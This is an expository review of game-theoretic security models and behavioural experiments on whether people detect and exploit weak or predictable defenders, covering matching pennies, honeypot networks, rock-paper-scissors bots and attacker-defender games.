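# Do human attackers exploit suboptimal defenders? Evidence from security games and classifier red-teaming

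## What a suboptimal defence is and how it can be exploited

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or patrols to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses where or how to strike. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program built on such a model, to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshals Service has used IRIS, a similar program, to assign marshals to flights. Both programs compute schedules on the assumption that the attacker will find and carry out the best available attack.

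The assumption that attackers find the best attack is doubtful for humans. If it holds, every departure from optimal defence leaves the defender worse off. Otherwise, some departures do no harm, and a defence that theory ranks lower may work better in practice. Whether people in the attacker's role notice and exploit a weak defence therefore matters for guards and patrols, and for testing computer programs by having people attack them with permission.

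### A game with two targets

Suppose target A is worth 3 to the attacker, target B is worth 1, and the defender can cover only one. Attacking the uncovered target earns the attacker its full value, attacking the covered target earns nothing, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. These gains and losses are the game's payoffs. *The Compleat Strategyst* (Williams, 1954), an early primer on game theory, works through the same problem with two military installations, one three times as valuable as the other.

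A defender who covers A every day loses 1 each day, because B is left open, and one who covers B every day loses 3. The defender can lose less with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose the defender covers A with probability *c* and B the rest of the time. An attack on A then earns 3 × (1 − *c*) on average, and an attack on B earns 1 × *c*, because B is unguarded whenever the defender covers A. Both attacks earn 0.75 when *c* is 3/4. At any other value of *c*, the attacker can average more than 0.75 by attacking A if *c* is lower or B if it is higher.

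The best response to a strategy is the action with the highest expected payoff against it. The equilibrium defence, which is optimal if the attacker always plays the best response, is to cover A three-quarters of the time. Williams arrived at the same 3:1 odds.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) give the general form in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The attacker's expected payoff from a target is the average of the payoffs when it is covered and when it is uncovered, weighted by the probability of each. The attacker's best response is to attack the target with the highest expected payoff, and the defender looks for the mixed strategy that minimises this highest payoff. They prove that, in security games, the strategies that achieve this minimum are exactly those the defender could play in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

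### Why choices against an equilibrium defence reveal no skill

Against the 3/4 defence, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.75 whether they attack A or B. A professional who has watched the guard for a month does no better on average than someone who tosses a coin or someone who always attacks A because it is bigger. Williams noted that in all two-by-two games that call for mixed strategies, once one side plays its best mix, the other side's play cannot change the average payoff.

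The attacker's equilibrium strategy is to strike A a quarter of the time and B three-quarters. It favours the poorer target because these proportions leave the defender with nothing to gain by moving the guard. Shachat and Swarthout (2008) point out in *How do people play against Nash opponents in games* that a player's equilibrium proportions depend on the opponent's payoffs, not the player's own. An attacker facing a defender who already plays the 3/4 mix therefore has no payoff reason to keep to its own equilibrium proportions. The attacks recorded against such a defender may reveal habits or tastes, but they don't measure skill.

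The attacker's choice is uninformative only among targets that the equilibrium defence makes equally attractive. If there is also a target C worth 0.5, the defender leaves it open because attacking it earns less than the 0.75 available elsewhere, so choosing C is a mistake.

### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a mixed strategy first, and the attacker chooses after learning the probability of each defensive action. The attacker doesn't learn which action the defender will take that day, as *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) explains. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual justification for this model, which is that a defender acts every day and so builds a reputation for a particular mix. That argument assumes the attacker watches for long enough before striking. Korzhyk and colleagues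 doubt that all attackers do, because surveillance takes resources and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to see.

Committing to a strategy first can help the defender. Yang (2014), in *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, reproduces a small game in which the leader earns 2 if both sides move at once, 3 by committing to a single action, and 3.5 by committing to an even mix of two actions. Moving first makes no difference in the two-target game because that game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and the Nash and Stackelberg solutions coincide in finite two-player zero-sum games.

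Deployed security games are not zero-sum, so a better defence may also let the attacker earn more. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with four targets, which a single guard must cover in fixed pairs. Only one pair attracts the attacker. If both sides move at once, the guard always covers that pair. The attacker earns 3 by attacking the target where the defender loses most, and the defender gets −2. If the defender commits first, they split the cover evenly between the pairs. The attacker then earns 3.5, but by attacking a target that matters much less to the defender, who gets 9.5. The attacker's extra half point therefore does not mean that the defender made a mistake. This complication does not arise in zero-sum games, where every point the attacker gains is a point the defender loses.

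### Measuring a weakness and its use

If the defender instead covers each target half the time, ignoring the difference in value, an attack on A earns 1.5 and an attack on B earns 0.5. The attacker's best response is to strike A every time, which earns 0.75 more than the attacker could get against the equilibrium defence. This difference is the defence's exploitability.

| Chance that the defender covers A | Attack on A earns | Attack on B earns | Best response | Exploitability |
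|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.00 | A | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.70 | A | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | either | 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.90 | B | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | B | 0.25 |

Giving A too little cover hurts the defender three times as much, per percentage point, as giving it too much, so the size of a mistake in the defender's probabilities is a poor guide to how much the defender loses.

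Exploitability describes what a perfect attacker could take. What an actual attacker takes needs a second number, the exploitation share:

exploitation share = (the attacker's expected payoff − the equilibrium payoff) ÷ exploitability

An attacker who picks at random against the even split earns 1.0 on average. This is 0.25 above the equilibrium payoff, and the largest possible gain is 0.75, so the exploitation share is one third. Always striking A achieves the full gain, a share of 100%. Always striking B earns 0.5, which is less than the attacker could have earned against a perfect defender, so the share is minus one third.

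The name is not standard, but the idea has a precedent in research on poker programs. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define exploitability as what a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. They also report how much of the best-response gain a strategy captures. One cautious strategy captured 46% of that gain with only 6% of the counter-exploitation risk of a full best response.

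The exploitation share is undefined at equilibrium, where it divides zero by zero, and unreliable near it. With 70% cover on A, for example, exploitability is only 0.15, but luck alone moves the average winnings from 100 attacks on A by about 0.14 (one standard deviation). It is better to use the expected payoff of the attacker's choices, as Li and Huang do in their calculations, than the actual winnings.

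An attacker can also earn a high share by accident. The coin-tosser earns a third of the available gain and the attacker who always goes for the bigger prize earns all of it, though neither has looked at the defence. If the cover on A rises to 90%, the second attacker earns 0.30 where the equilibrium payoff is 0.75, for a share of minus 300%. To tell whether attackers respond to a weakness, an experimenter has to change the defence and see whether the attacks change too.

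### Predicting a defender and acting on the prediction

To exploit a weak defence deliberately, an attacker has to estimate how the defender distributes coverage across targets and then choose the target with the highest expected payoff under that estimate. An attacker can succeed at one step and fail at the other, and Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, warn against taking either for granted when the opponent plays a mixed strategy.

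Prediction is hard because the attacker sees only the defender's individual choices and has to infer the probabilities from them. Suppose the attacker's best response changes when the defender covers A 75% of the time. If the defender actually covers A half the time, it takes roughly 16 days of observation to put two standard errors between the true figure and that threshold. If the defender covers A 70% of the time, it takes about 340 days. Computer programs also need many observations. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, Li and Huang's program needs on the order of a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time where equilibrium calls for 10%, but a match of 800 hands supplies only tens of observations for each type of decision.

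The attacker's estimate need not be accurate, though. In the two-target game, any belief that the cover on A is below 75% leads the attacker to strike A. An attacker who thinks the guard is at A one day in ten, when the truth is one in two, still earns the full 1.5. Small errors change the choice only near the threshold, where they reduce the payoff only slightly. For example, an attacker who believes the cover is 80% when it is 70% strikes B and earns 0.70 instead of 0.90.

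Another attacker knows exactly how the defender behaves, but reasons that because A is open half the time, half the attacks should go there. This attacker's payoff is 1.0, the same as the coin-tosser's. An experimenter couldn't tell the two apart from their earnings, and would have to ask each of them what they expected the defender to do.

Attackers may also have a good reason not to exploit a weak defender fully. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that a model of an opponent can be wrong because the opponent has changed strategy since the observations, or because the observations are too few and too noisy. A best response to a wrong model can do very badly. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes the same trade-off for poker, where equilibrium play is safe but wins less than it could against a weak opponent. The attacker who strikes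 A a quarter of the time and B three-quarters is playing safe, since that mix earns 0.75 whatever the defender does. Its exploitation share against the even split is zero, but it can be a reasonable choice if the defender might notice a run of attacks on A and move the guard there.

### Three meanings of "suboptimal"

So far, a suboptimal defence has meant an exploitable one, which gives a perfect attacker more than the equilibrium payoff. A defence can also be suboptimal against particular attackers. Suppose every attacker chooses a target by tossing a coin. The equilibrium defence loses 0.75 per attack, as it does against any attacker. Covering A every day is exploitable, but it loses only 0.5 per attack here, because half the attacks run into the guard and the other half take a target worth 1. The equilibrium defence is therefore suboptimal against these attackers, even though no attacker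 can exploit it.

Yang argues that in real security work, human attackers deviate from the optimal choice, and a defence designed for perfect attackers fails to take advantage of their known weaknesses. Yang predicts their behaviour partly with quantal response, a model in which people choose better actions more often but not always. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion formally. When its attacker combines the best response with a stubborn strategy, the Stackelberg defence no longer suits the defender.

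The two standards make different assumptions about how much the defender knows about the attackers and how long the attackers will behave the same way. A defender who tunes the defence to observed behaviour is relying on that behaviour to last. If the coin-tossers discover that B is always open, the loss from covering A every day rises from 0.5 to 1, which is worse than the 0.75 that the equilibrium defence guarantees.

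A learned classifier is a program trained on examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam. For these programs, "suboptimal" usually has a third meaning, which is that the classifier makes errors an attacker can find. Often nobody can compute an equilibrium payoff for the contest between attacker and classifier, so there is no baseline for measuring an exploitation share.

### Three views of the human attacker

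People who face an exploitable defence might respond in one of three ways. With some experience or information, they might move towards the best response and gain much of what it offers. They might exploit only large and simple weaknesses and ignore small or complicated ones. Or they might follow their own preferences, such as a liking for rich targets or a dislike of getting caught, and profit from a weak defence only where its weaknesses happen to match those preferences.

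## The case that people find and exploit a weak defence

The most direct evidence for this view comes from a game that isn't a security game and has no targets or guards. Shachat and Swarthout had 102 students at the University of Arizona each play 200 rounds against a computer program, and varied how far the program's play was from equilibrium. In two well-known earlier studies, from 1962 and 1972, players faced only one weak opponent. The Arizona study used ten, so it could show how large a weakness has to be before people exploit it.

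### Matching pennies against a hidden program

The game is an uneven version of matching pennies. Two players, Row and Column, each choose Left or Right. Column pays Row 1 token if both choose Left, 2 tokens if both choose Right, and nothing if their choices differ.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Left | Row +1, Column −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays Right | 0, 0 | Row +2, Column −2 |

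In equilibrium both players choose Left two thirds of the time, and Row wins two thirds of a token per round on average. Row's best response is to always play Left if Column plays Left more than two thirds of the time, and to always play Right if Column plays Left less often. Column wants to avoid a match, so its best responses are the reverse.

Half the students played Row and half played Column. Each faced a program that chose Left with a fixed probability between 19% and 91%. The students knew that they would meet the same "decision maker" in every round, but not that it was a computer or how it chose. To make the opponent seem human, the software paired each Row student with a Column student and held back the program's moves until both had chosen. The screen always listed both players' choices from every past round. Each token was worth 10 cents, and Column players started with 250 tokens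 because they could only lose tokens.

A Row player can exploit a program that plays Left 35% of the time by always choosing Right, which wins 2 × 0.65 = 1.30 per round, 0.63 more than at equilibrium. A Column player can exploit such a program by always choosing Left, which loses 0.35 per round instead of the equilibrium 0.67, a gain of 0.32.

| Program plays Left | Pairs of students | Row's best response | Gain for Row | Column's best response | Gain for Column |
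|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 4 | Right | 0.95 | Left | 0.48 |
| 27% | 4 | Right | 0.79 | Left | 0.40 |
| 35% | 4 | Right | 0.63 | Left | 0.32 |
| 43% | 4 | Right | 0.47 | Left | 0.24 |
| 51% | 7 | Right | 0.31 | Left | 0.16 |
| 59% | 4 | Right | 0.15 | Left | 0.08 |
| 67% | 3 | Left | 0.00 | Right | 0.01 |
| 75% | 7 | Left | 0.08 | Right | 0.17 |
| 83% | 8 | Left | 0.16 | Right | 0.33 |
| 91% | 6 | Left | 0.24 | Right | 0.49 |

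Over 200 rounds, the gain at 35% is about $12.70 for Row and $6.30 for Column. Row would win about $13.30 at equilibrium, so a Row player could nearly double that amount.

### How many students moved towards the best response

Few people choose the same action 100 times running, so Shachat and Swarthout tested the last 100 rounds for a weaker pattern they call "better responding". Where Left was the best response, a student passed by choosing Left more than 75 times, significantly more often than the equilibrium two thirds. Where Right was the best response, a student passed by choosing Left fewer than 41 times, significantly less than half. They used half instead of two thirds because students facing a near-equilibrium program already played Left less than two thirds of the time, which would have made a two-thirds benchmark too easy to pass.

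By this test, 35 of the 51 Row players and 34 of the 51 Column players were better responding. All 16 Row players who failed faced a program that played Left between 50% and 80% of the time, where there was least to gain. Every Column player passed when the program played Left more than 80% of the time. Below equilibrium the Column players were less consistent, and all of them passed only when it played Left less than 35% of the time.

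Students also generally earned significantly more than the equilibrium payoff once the program was more than about 15 percentage points from equilibrium. The exception was again the Column players when the program played Left too rarely. Some of them gained nothing even when it played Left only about 30% of the time, while others earned close to the maximum.

Because different students faced different programs, the results also show whether students were responding to the weakness or just preferred the action that earned more. Over all 200 rounds, Row players chose Left 16% of the time on average when the program's share of Left was below half, and 84% of the time when it was above 80%. A fixed preference for either action can't explain that difference, but it could explain an individual result. One Column player chose Left in all 200 rounds against a program that played Left 54% of the time.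 This was the best response, but the student may have preferred to risk 1 token instead of 2.

### How much of the gain they took

A student can pass the test without taking most of the gain. When Left is best, a student who chooses it 76 times in 100 passes with an exploitation share of only 28%. The equilibrium mix is already two thirds Left, so only choices of Left beyond the first 67 add to the gain. When Right is best, a student who just passes has a share of 40%.

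The same arithmetic changes how to interpret the Column players' weaker results. If a student fails to choose the best response in a fraction *e* of rounds, the exploitation share is 1 − 1.5*e* when the best response is Right and 1 − 3*e* when it is Left. The same error rate therefore removes twice as much of the available gain when Left is best.

When the program played Left less than half the time, Row players chose their best response, Right, in 84% of rounds and captured about 76% of the available gain. Column players chose theirs, Left, in 86% of rounds but captured only about 57%. Although they exploited the weakness about as often on average, they had less to gain from it, and each mistake lost them a larger share of that gain.

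Students varied widely around these averages. One Column player, facing a program that played Left 37.5% of the time, chose Left in 66% of rounds and earned slightly less than in equilibrium. Another, facing a program that played Left 33.5% of the time, chose Left in 99% of rounds and earned 97% of the available gain. Shachat and Swarthout attribute such differences to how quickly each student discounts old observations.

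### Why some students missed the gain

Low stakes alone don't seem to explain the failures, though a student has little reason to chase a few cents. The Row players facing 83% Left could gain only 0.16 tokens per round, and by the end they were taking at least part of it, while some Column players passed up twice as much at 35%.

A closer comparison is with the Column players who faced a program that played Left about half the time. They too could gain about 0.16 per round, and their best response was also Left. Of the seven whose program played Left in 49% to 53% of rounds, five chose Left in 68% of rounds or fewer, and so earned roughly the equilibrium payoff or less.

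Part of the difference may be due to how easy the weakness was to see. A student who counted the program's moves would need about 21 rounds to put two standard errors between 83% and the two-thirds threshold, but about 41 rounds for 51%. At 35% it takes only 9 rounds, so difficulty seeing the weakness can't explain the Column players who failed there. At 59% it takes about 165, nearly the whole experiment. The 15-point limit is therefore not clear evidence that people overlook small weaknesses, since even a careful observer would have had trouble detecting a weakness close to equilibrium.

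Another possible explanation is that Column could only lose tokens or break even. People often take more risks in that position, and Right was the riskier choice because it put 2 tokens at stake instead of 1. Shachat and Swarthout considered this explanation and found no strong evidence for it.

Some students were also slow to adapt. One Row player chose Left in only 48.5% of the 200 rounds against a program that played Left 82.5% of the time. Many students moved closer to the best response between the first 100 rounds and the second, but the experiment cannot separate learning about the opponent from learning how the game worked.

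### Earlier experiments

Two older studies also support this, though one is weaker evidence than it first appears. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) describes both. In Bernhardt Lieberman's experiment, published in 1962, the experimenter played an equilibrium mix for 100 rounds and then switched to an even split without telling the players. Players chose the best response about 20% of the time right after the switch and about 70% of the time by the end.

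In Lieberman's game, however, the player's own equilibrium mix used that same action 75% of the time. Shachat and Swarthout point out that players who moved towards the best response were therefore also moving towards equilibrium, so the result cannot show which of the two explains their behaviour. Under the payoffs they reproduce, a player who chose the action 70% of the time would still earn slightly less than the equilibrium payoff, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that Lieberman's players earned significantly more.

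Fox (1972), in *The learning of strategies in a simple, two‐person zero‐sum game without saddlepoint*, avoided this problem. The computer chose between its two actions with fixed probabilities of 60% and 40%. The player's best response was an action that their equilibrium mix used only 21% of the time, so exploiting the computer meant moving away from equilibrium. Players chose that action slightly more than half the time at first and about 75% of the time late in the 200 rounds. By then they were taking roughly two thirds of the available gain. Kahan and Goehring (1973), in *Responsiveness in two‐person zero‐sum games*, tested 36 people with several payoff tables and opposing mixes, and also found that they detected and exploited an opponent who played badly.

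### Attacking a network with decoys

In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms* (2019), Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues recruited 304 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to attack a simulated network of five computers, or nodes. Each person played 50 rounds. In every round the defender turned some nodes into honeypots, which are decoys meant to catch intruders, and the attacker then chose one node to attack or passed. Attacking a real node won points and attacking a honeypot lost them. Participants received $1 plus a bonus of up to $3.25 that depended on their score.

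Attackers saw the possible win and loss for each node, so they could make an informed choice from the start. They did not see where the decoys were, and after each round they learned only their own result. The defender had a budget of 40, which was enough for two or three decoys.

Each participant faced one of three defenders. The fixed defender put decoys on nodes 2 and 5, the two most valuable, in every round. The second defender picked a combination of decoys at random from a fixed set. The adaptive defender favoured nodes where it had often caught the attacker, while still trying nodes it had seldom used.

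| Node | Win if real | Loss if decoy | Fixed defender | Chance of a decoy under the random mix | Average result under the random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | real | 30% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | decoy | 65% | −6.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | real | 44% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | real | 30% | 8.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | decoy | 60% | −1.1 |

An attacker who always chose node 3 or node 4 would score 750 against the fixed defender. The best plan against the random mix was to attack node 4 every time, for an expected total of about 447.

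| Defender | Average score | Median | Lowest and highest | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 612 | 675 | −375 and 750 | 750 |
| Random mix | 248 | 290 | −185 and 570 | 447 |
| Adaptive | 173 | 160 | −85 and 640 | depends on the attacker's choices |

The 101 people who faced the fixed defender scored 82% of the maximum on average, and half scored 90% or more. An attacker who picked nodes at random would have averaged about 50 points. Most people found a safe node early and stayed with it. In a longer account of the same experiment, *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues add that fewer than 10% of these attackers were still hitting decoys after round 25. One person scored −375, and they suspect that person was rushing through the task.

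Converting these scores into exploitation shares requires the equilibrium payoff, which the random mix does not provide. That mix is not a Nash equilibrium for the payoffs that attackers saw, although Gutierrez and colleagues describe it as one. Node 4 was clearly the best target, and if an attacker always chose it, the defender would do better by putting a decoy there every time. The probabilities fit a slightly different game, in which attacks are free. If the attack cost is added back to each node's win and the result is multiplied by the chance that the node is real, nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 all come to about 13.9.

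The equilibrium defence for the actual payoffs is stronger. The budget allows decoys on at most two of nodes 2 to 5 at once. A defender can spread them so that these four nodes are equally attractive, and also place a decoy on node 1 often enough that it is no more attractive than the others. This limits the attacker to about 2.9 points per round, or 147 over the whole game. With this defence as the baseline, attackers' average exploitation share against the fixed defender was about 77%.

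Against the random mix, the share was only about 34%. The condition meant as a hard-to-beat benchmark was therefore a second weak defence, and people failed to exploit most of its weakness. Node 4 was a decoy in three rounds out of ten, but leaving it after a loss was a mistake because no other node had as high an average return. Attackers switched less as the game went on, but not enough to get near 447. A memory-based learning model reproduced much of what people did against the fixed and adaptive defenders.

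### Whether any of this is a security task

Matching pennies is much simpler than planning an attack. The students in Arizona chose between two labels, saw every past move of their opponent, and played 200 rounds against a program that never changed. Real attackers have many targets, seldom see what the defender did elsewhere, and may get few attempts. The students who missed large weaknesses were playing as Column, the role closest to an intruder's because Column wanted to avoid a match.

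The decoy experiment addresses several of these points. Its participants knew that they were attacking a defended network, had five targets with different risks, and saw only the results of their own attacks. They had a quarter as many rounds as the students, but still earned most of the reward available against the fixed defender. They may have favoured node 4 anyway, because it combined a fair prize with a small loss. But that can't fully explain the result, because node 4 was also the best target under the random mix, and people chose it less often there.

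The participants were not hackers and did not need to know anything about computer security. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that this does not matter for their question, because every attack on a real node succeeded automatically. This gave each participant an expert's technical ability and left only the choice of target. The researchers assume that expert hackers make that choice with the same general reasoning as anyone else. The experiment did not test this assumption, and experienced intruders might have learned to recognise a decoy or to tolerate an occasional loss.

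The fixed defender was also unusually easy to predict because it never randomised. An attacker could learn everything about node 2 or node 5 from a single loss there. The students in Arizona had to judge probabilities, but they could see every past move on the screen. The attackers who faced the random mix had to judge probabilities from their own wins and losses alone, which is closer to the position of someone probing a randomised patrol. They took only about a third of the available gain.

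## The case that people exploit only large and simple weaknesses

One explanation for the poor results against the random decoys is that people notice a weakness only when it is large and easy to see. On this view, an attacker will exploit a guard who never visits a gate, but will overlook one who visits slightly too seldom or whose absences depend on where the guard stood the day before.

A weakness can be hard to see because the defender's proportions are slightly wrong, or because the proportions are right but the order is predictable. In the two-target game, suppose the guard covers A for three days and B on the fourth, then repeats the cycle. The guard is at A three-quarters of the time, as in the equilibrium defence, so an attacker who only counts visits will find nothing wrong. An attacker who knows the cycle can strike the open target every day and average 1.5, as much as the best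 response earns against an even split.

### Rock-paper-scissors against programs that track habits

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, so an opponent can exploit any habit. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had 194 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. The students knew nothing about their opponent. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

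Each bot counted one kind of habit in the student's play, used the counts to predict the next move, and played whatever would beat it. The simplest bots kept three counts: how often the student shifted up (such as from rock to paper, because paper beats rock), shifted down (such as from rock to scissors), or repeated a move. The most complex bots kept 27 counts because they tracked what the student did after every combination of two earlier events.

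| Habit that the bot tracked | Counts | Students | Who won more rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from the student's own last move | 3 | 21 | Students (17 of 21 came out ahead) |
| Shift from the bot's last move | 3 | 26 | Students (22 of 26 came out ahead) |
| Student's choice after each of their own moves | 9 | 24 | No clear difference |
| Student's choice after each of the bot's moves | 9 | 28 | Students |
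| Shift after a win, a loss or a tie | 9 | 22 | No clear difference |
| Choice after each pair of last moves by both sides | 27 | 25 | Bot |
| Choice after the student's own last two moves | 27 | 20 | Bot (4 of 20 students at least broke even) |
| Shift after each combination of last shift and last result | 27 | 26 | Bot (4 of 26 students at least broke even) |

The average margins ranged from about 50 more wins for the students to about 50 more wins for the bot.

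To beat a bot, a student had to work out which move it predicted and play a different one. If a student has mostly shifted up and has just played rock, the simplest bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so the student can win by playing rock again. This works until repeats become as common as shifts up.

All eight bots were about equally exploitable. A player who kept the same counts as the bot would know its next move except when two counts were tied, and could finish roughly 200 wins ahead. Students gained at most about a quarter of that against the simplest bots, and lost more often than they won against the most complex ones. Differences in exploitability therefore can't explain why students did better against the simpler bots.

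The bots differed in more than complexity, however. A bot that tracks two past events also picks up habits that depend on only one of them, so the complex bots were better at predicting the students as well as harder to read. Brockbank and Vul's *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors* reports an earlier experiment in which 116 people played in 58 fixed pairs. The bots did best with the habits that people had shown most strongly in those games. A student could lose to such a bot by being predictable, without missing any chance to exploit it that a person could realistically have found.

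Opponents who follow a rule of their own give a cleaner test. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* models the games from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), a later study by Brockbank and Vul. According to the modeling paper, people readily exploited an opponent with a simple rule, such as always playing rock after paper, but struggled to detect more complex dependencies between moves.

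Brockbank and Vul cite experiments in other settings in which people learned patterns of up to ten items by repeatedly practicing movement and visual tasks. People may therefore have trouble using a pattern during a contest rather than remembering it. Brockbank and Vul suggest a version of the game that shows the bot's rule on the screen throughout, so players would not need to discover or remember it.

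### Remembering a number while playing

If memory limits exploitation, giving people something else to remember should make them worse at exploiting an opponent. *Cognitive load and mixed strategies* (Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 130 students, who each played 100 rounds of a hiding game against a computer. The student chose Up or Down and earned nothing if the computer chose the same. Otherwise, one choice earned 1 point and the other 2. For simplicity, this report calls the 2-point choice Down. A student who plays the equilibrium mix earns an average of 0.67 points per round, whatever the computer does.

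Before each round, students saw a new one-digit or six-digit number, which they had to report after seeing the round's result. They recalled 98% of the short numbers and 88% of the long ones. Mistakes reduced the number of rounds they were paid for.

Every student played 50 rounds against one of two exploitable computers and 50 against a computer that tried to exploit them. One exploitable computer chose Up or Down with equal probability, so the best response was always Down. The other repeated the cycle Up, Down, Down. It played Up and Down in the equilibrium proportions, so students could gain only by noticing the order.

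The two exploiting computers played the equilibrium mix half the time. The rest of the time, one played against the mix of the student's last four choices, and the other looked for a common habit called win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss.

| Computer opponent | Best possible average | Average with one digit | Average with six digits | Average overall |
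|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Repeating cycle | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Plays against the last four choices | depends on the student's choices | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Plays against win-stay, lose-shift | depends on the student's choices | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The cycle offered twice as many extra points as the even split, but students gained about 0.12 points per round from each. Their exploitation share was about 36% against the even split and 18% against the cycle.

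After adjusting for the opponent, Duffy and colleagues found that students earned about 0.03 points more per round with the six-digit number than with the short one. The advantage came from the first 25 rounds of each block and disappeared in the second 25. Between the two halves, earnings rose by about 0.05 points with the short number but did not rise with the long one.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that students with spare memory experimented more at first, lost points by doing so, and then learned from the experiments. Fifty rounds were too few for the learning to make up for the lost points. The result counts against a simple version of the memory explanation, in which a distracted attacker always does worse, but it suggests that learning to exploit an opponent uses memory.

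The comparison has weaknesses. Each student played the exploitable computer under only one of the two loads, so each row of the table compares different people. Only 22 students played against the cycle while remembering a six-digit number, so a few who worked out the cycle could have raised the group's average considerably. Students also didn't have to remember the number between rounds, so they could have planned their next choice then.

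### When people defend as well as attack

In all these experiments, a researcher designed the weakness. Holt and Palfrey, in *Bilateral Conflict* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2022), let weaknesses arise naturally by having students play both roles. They put 96 students into 48 fixed pairs of one attacker and one defender. The attacker chose between two methods of attack, and the defender chose which to guard against. Each pair played 20 rounds with one set of payoffs and 20 with another.

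Holt and Palfrey varied the attacker's payoffs from method 1 and kept those from method 2 fixed. Method 2 earned the attacker 4 points if the defender guarded against it and 7 if the defender guarded against method 1. Each point was worth 10 cents. When they raised method 1's payoffs from 2 and 8 to 6 and 12, the attacker's equilibrium strategy did not change, because a defender in equilibrium guards against the improved method more often. When they doubled method 1's payoffs from 3 and 6 to 6 and 12, the attacker's equilibrium strategy was to use method 1 less often.

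The students didn't follow either prediction. The attackers used method 1 much more after both changes, and the defenders guarded against it more, but not enough.

Holt and Palfrey list how often each player in every pair chose each action, but not how much attackers gained over the equilibrium payoff. The last column below gives attackers' earnings estimated from those choice rates, assuming that the two players' choices were independent within each block of 20 rounds.

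| Method 1 pays if guarded / open | Defender guards against it: equilibrium, actual | Attacker uses it: equilibrium, actual | Equilibrium payoff | Best response to the average defence | Attackers' estimated payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | 44%, 59% | 33%, 33% | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.38 |
| 3 / 6 | 33%, 34% | 50%, 49% | 5.00 | 5.02 | 4.97 |
| 6 / 12, first group | 89%, 81% | 33%, 59% | 6.67 | 7.14 | 6.52 |
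| 6 / 12, second group | 89%, 83% | 33%, 63% | 6.67 | 7.04 | 6.81 |

Except when method 1 paid 3 or 6, defenders deviated from equilibrium in a way that would have let attackers earn about 0.4 points more per round. On average, attackers gained almost none of this. Across the two groups that played with payoffs of 6 and 12, attackers earned an estimated 6.67, the equilibrium payoff.

In the first of those groups, the attackers who used method 1 the most faced defenders who never left it open, so they gained nothing from the defenders who did. The average rates alone therefore overstate how well attackers in that group did, suggesting that they earned 0.18 more than at equilibrium.

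Some attackers missed large and simple weaknesses. One defender in the first group left method 1 open in 15 of 20 rounds, but the attacker used it only twice. That attacker earned at most $11.10, regardless of which two rounds those were, and would have earned $21.00 by using method 1 in every round.

Other pairs suggest how much the size of the gain matters. When method 1 paid 2 or 8, three defenders guarded against it in at least 19 of 20 rounds, so the best response was always method 2. Their attackers used method 2 in 100%, 80% and 60% of rounds. When method 1 paid 6 or 12, seven defenders guarded against it in every round. The best response was again method 2, but six of the seven attackers used it at most once. The defenders' behaviour was equally easy to see in both games, but switching to method 2 gained 50 cents per attack in the first game and only 10 cents in the second.

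This comparison involves only nine pairs, one of which appears under both sets of payoffs. The players in a pair also influenced each other. A defender may have constantly guarded against method 1 because the attacker kept using it, and the attacker may have expected the defender to follow any switch.

Holt and Palfrey explain their results with quantal response, which fits the data much better than equilibrium does. Their estimate implies that an attacker picks the better method 67% of the time when it pays 10 cents more, and 89% of the time when it pays 30 cents more. On this account, people exploit a weakness more often as the gain from it increases, with no cutoff below which they ignore it completely.

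### Play when there is nothing to exploit

To recognise exploitation, an experimenter needs to know how people play against an opponent with no weakness. *Man versus Nash* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2011) provides this baseline for the uneven matching pennies game from Arizona. Thirty students played it in pairs for 23 rounds. The researchers then replaced each student's opponent, without telling them, with a program that played the equilibrium mix until round 200. Another 30 students did the same in a different game.

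In the last 100 rounds of matching pennies, the Row players chose Left between 43% and 72% of the time. The Column players' rates ranged from 1% to 80%, even though every choice had the same expected payoff. Shachat and colleagues rejected the equilibrium proportion of two thirds for 6 of the 15 Row players and 14 of the 15 Column players.

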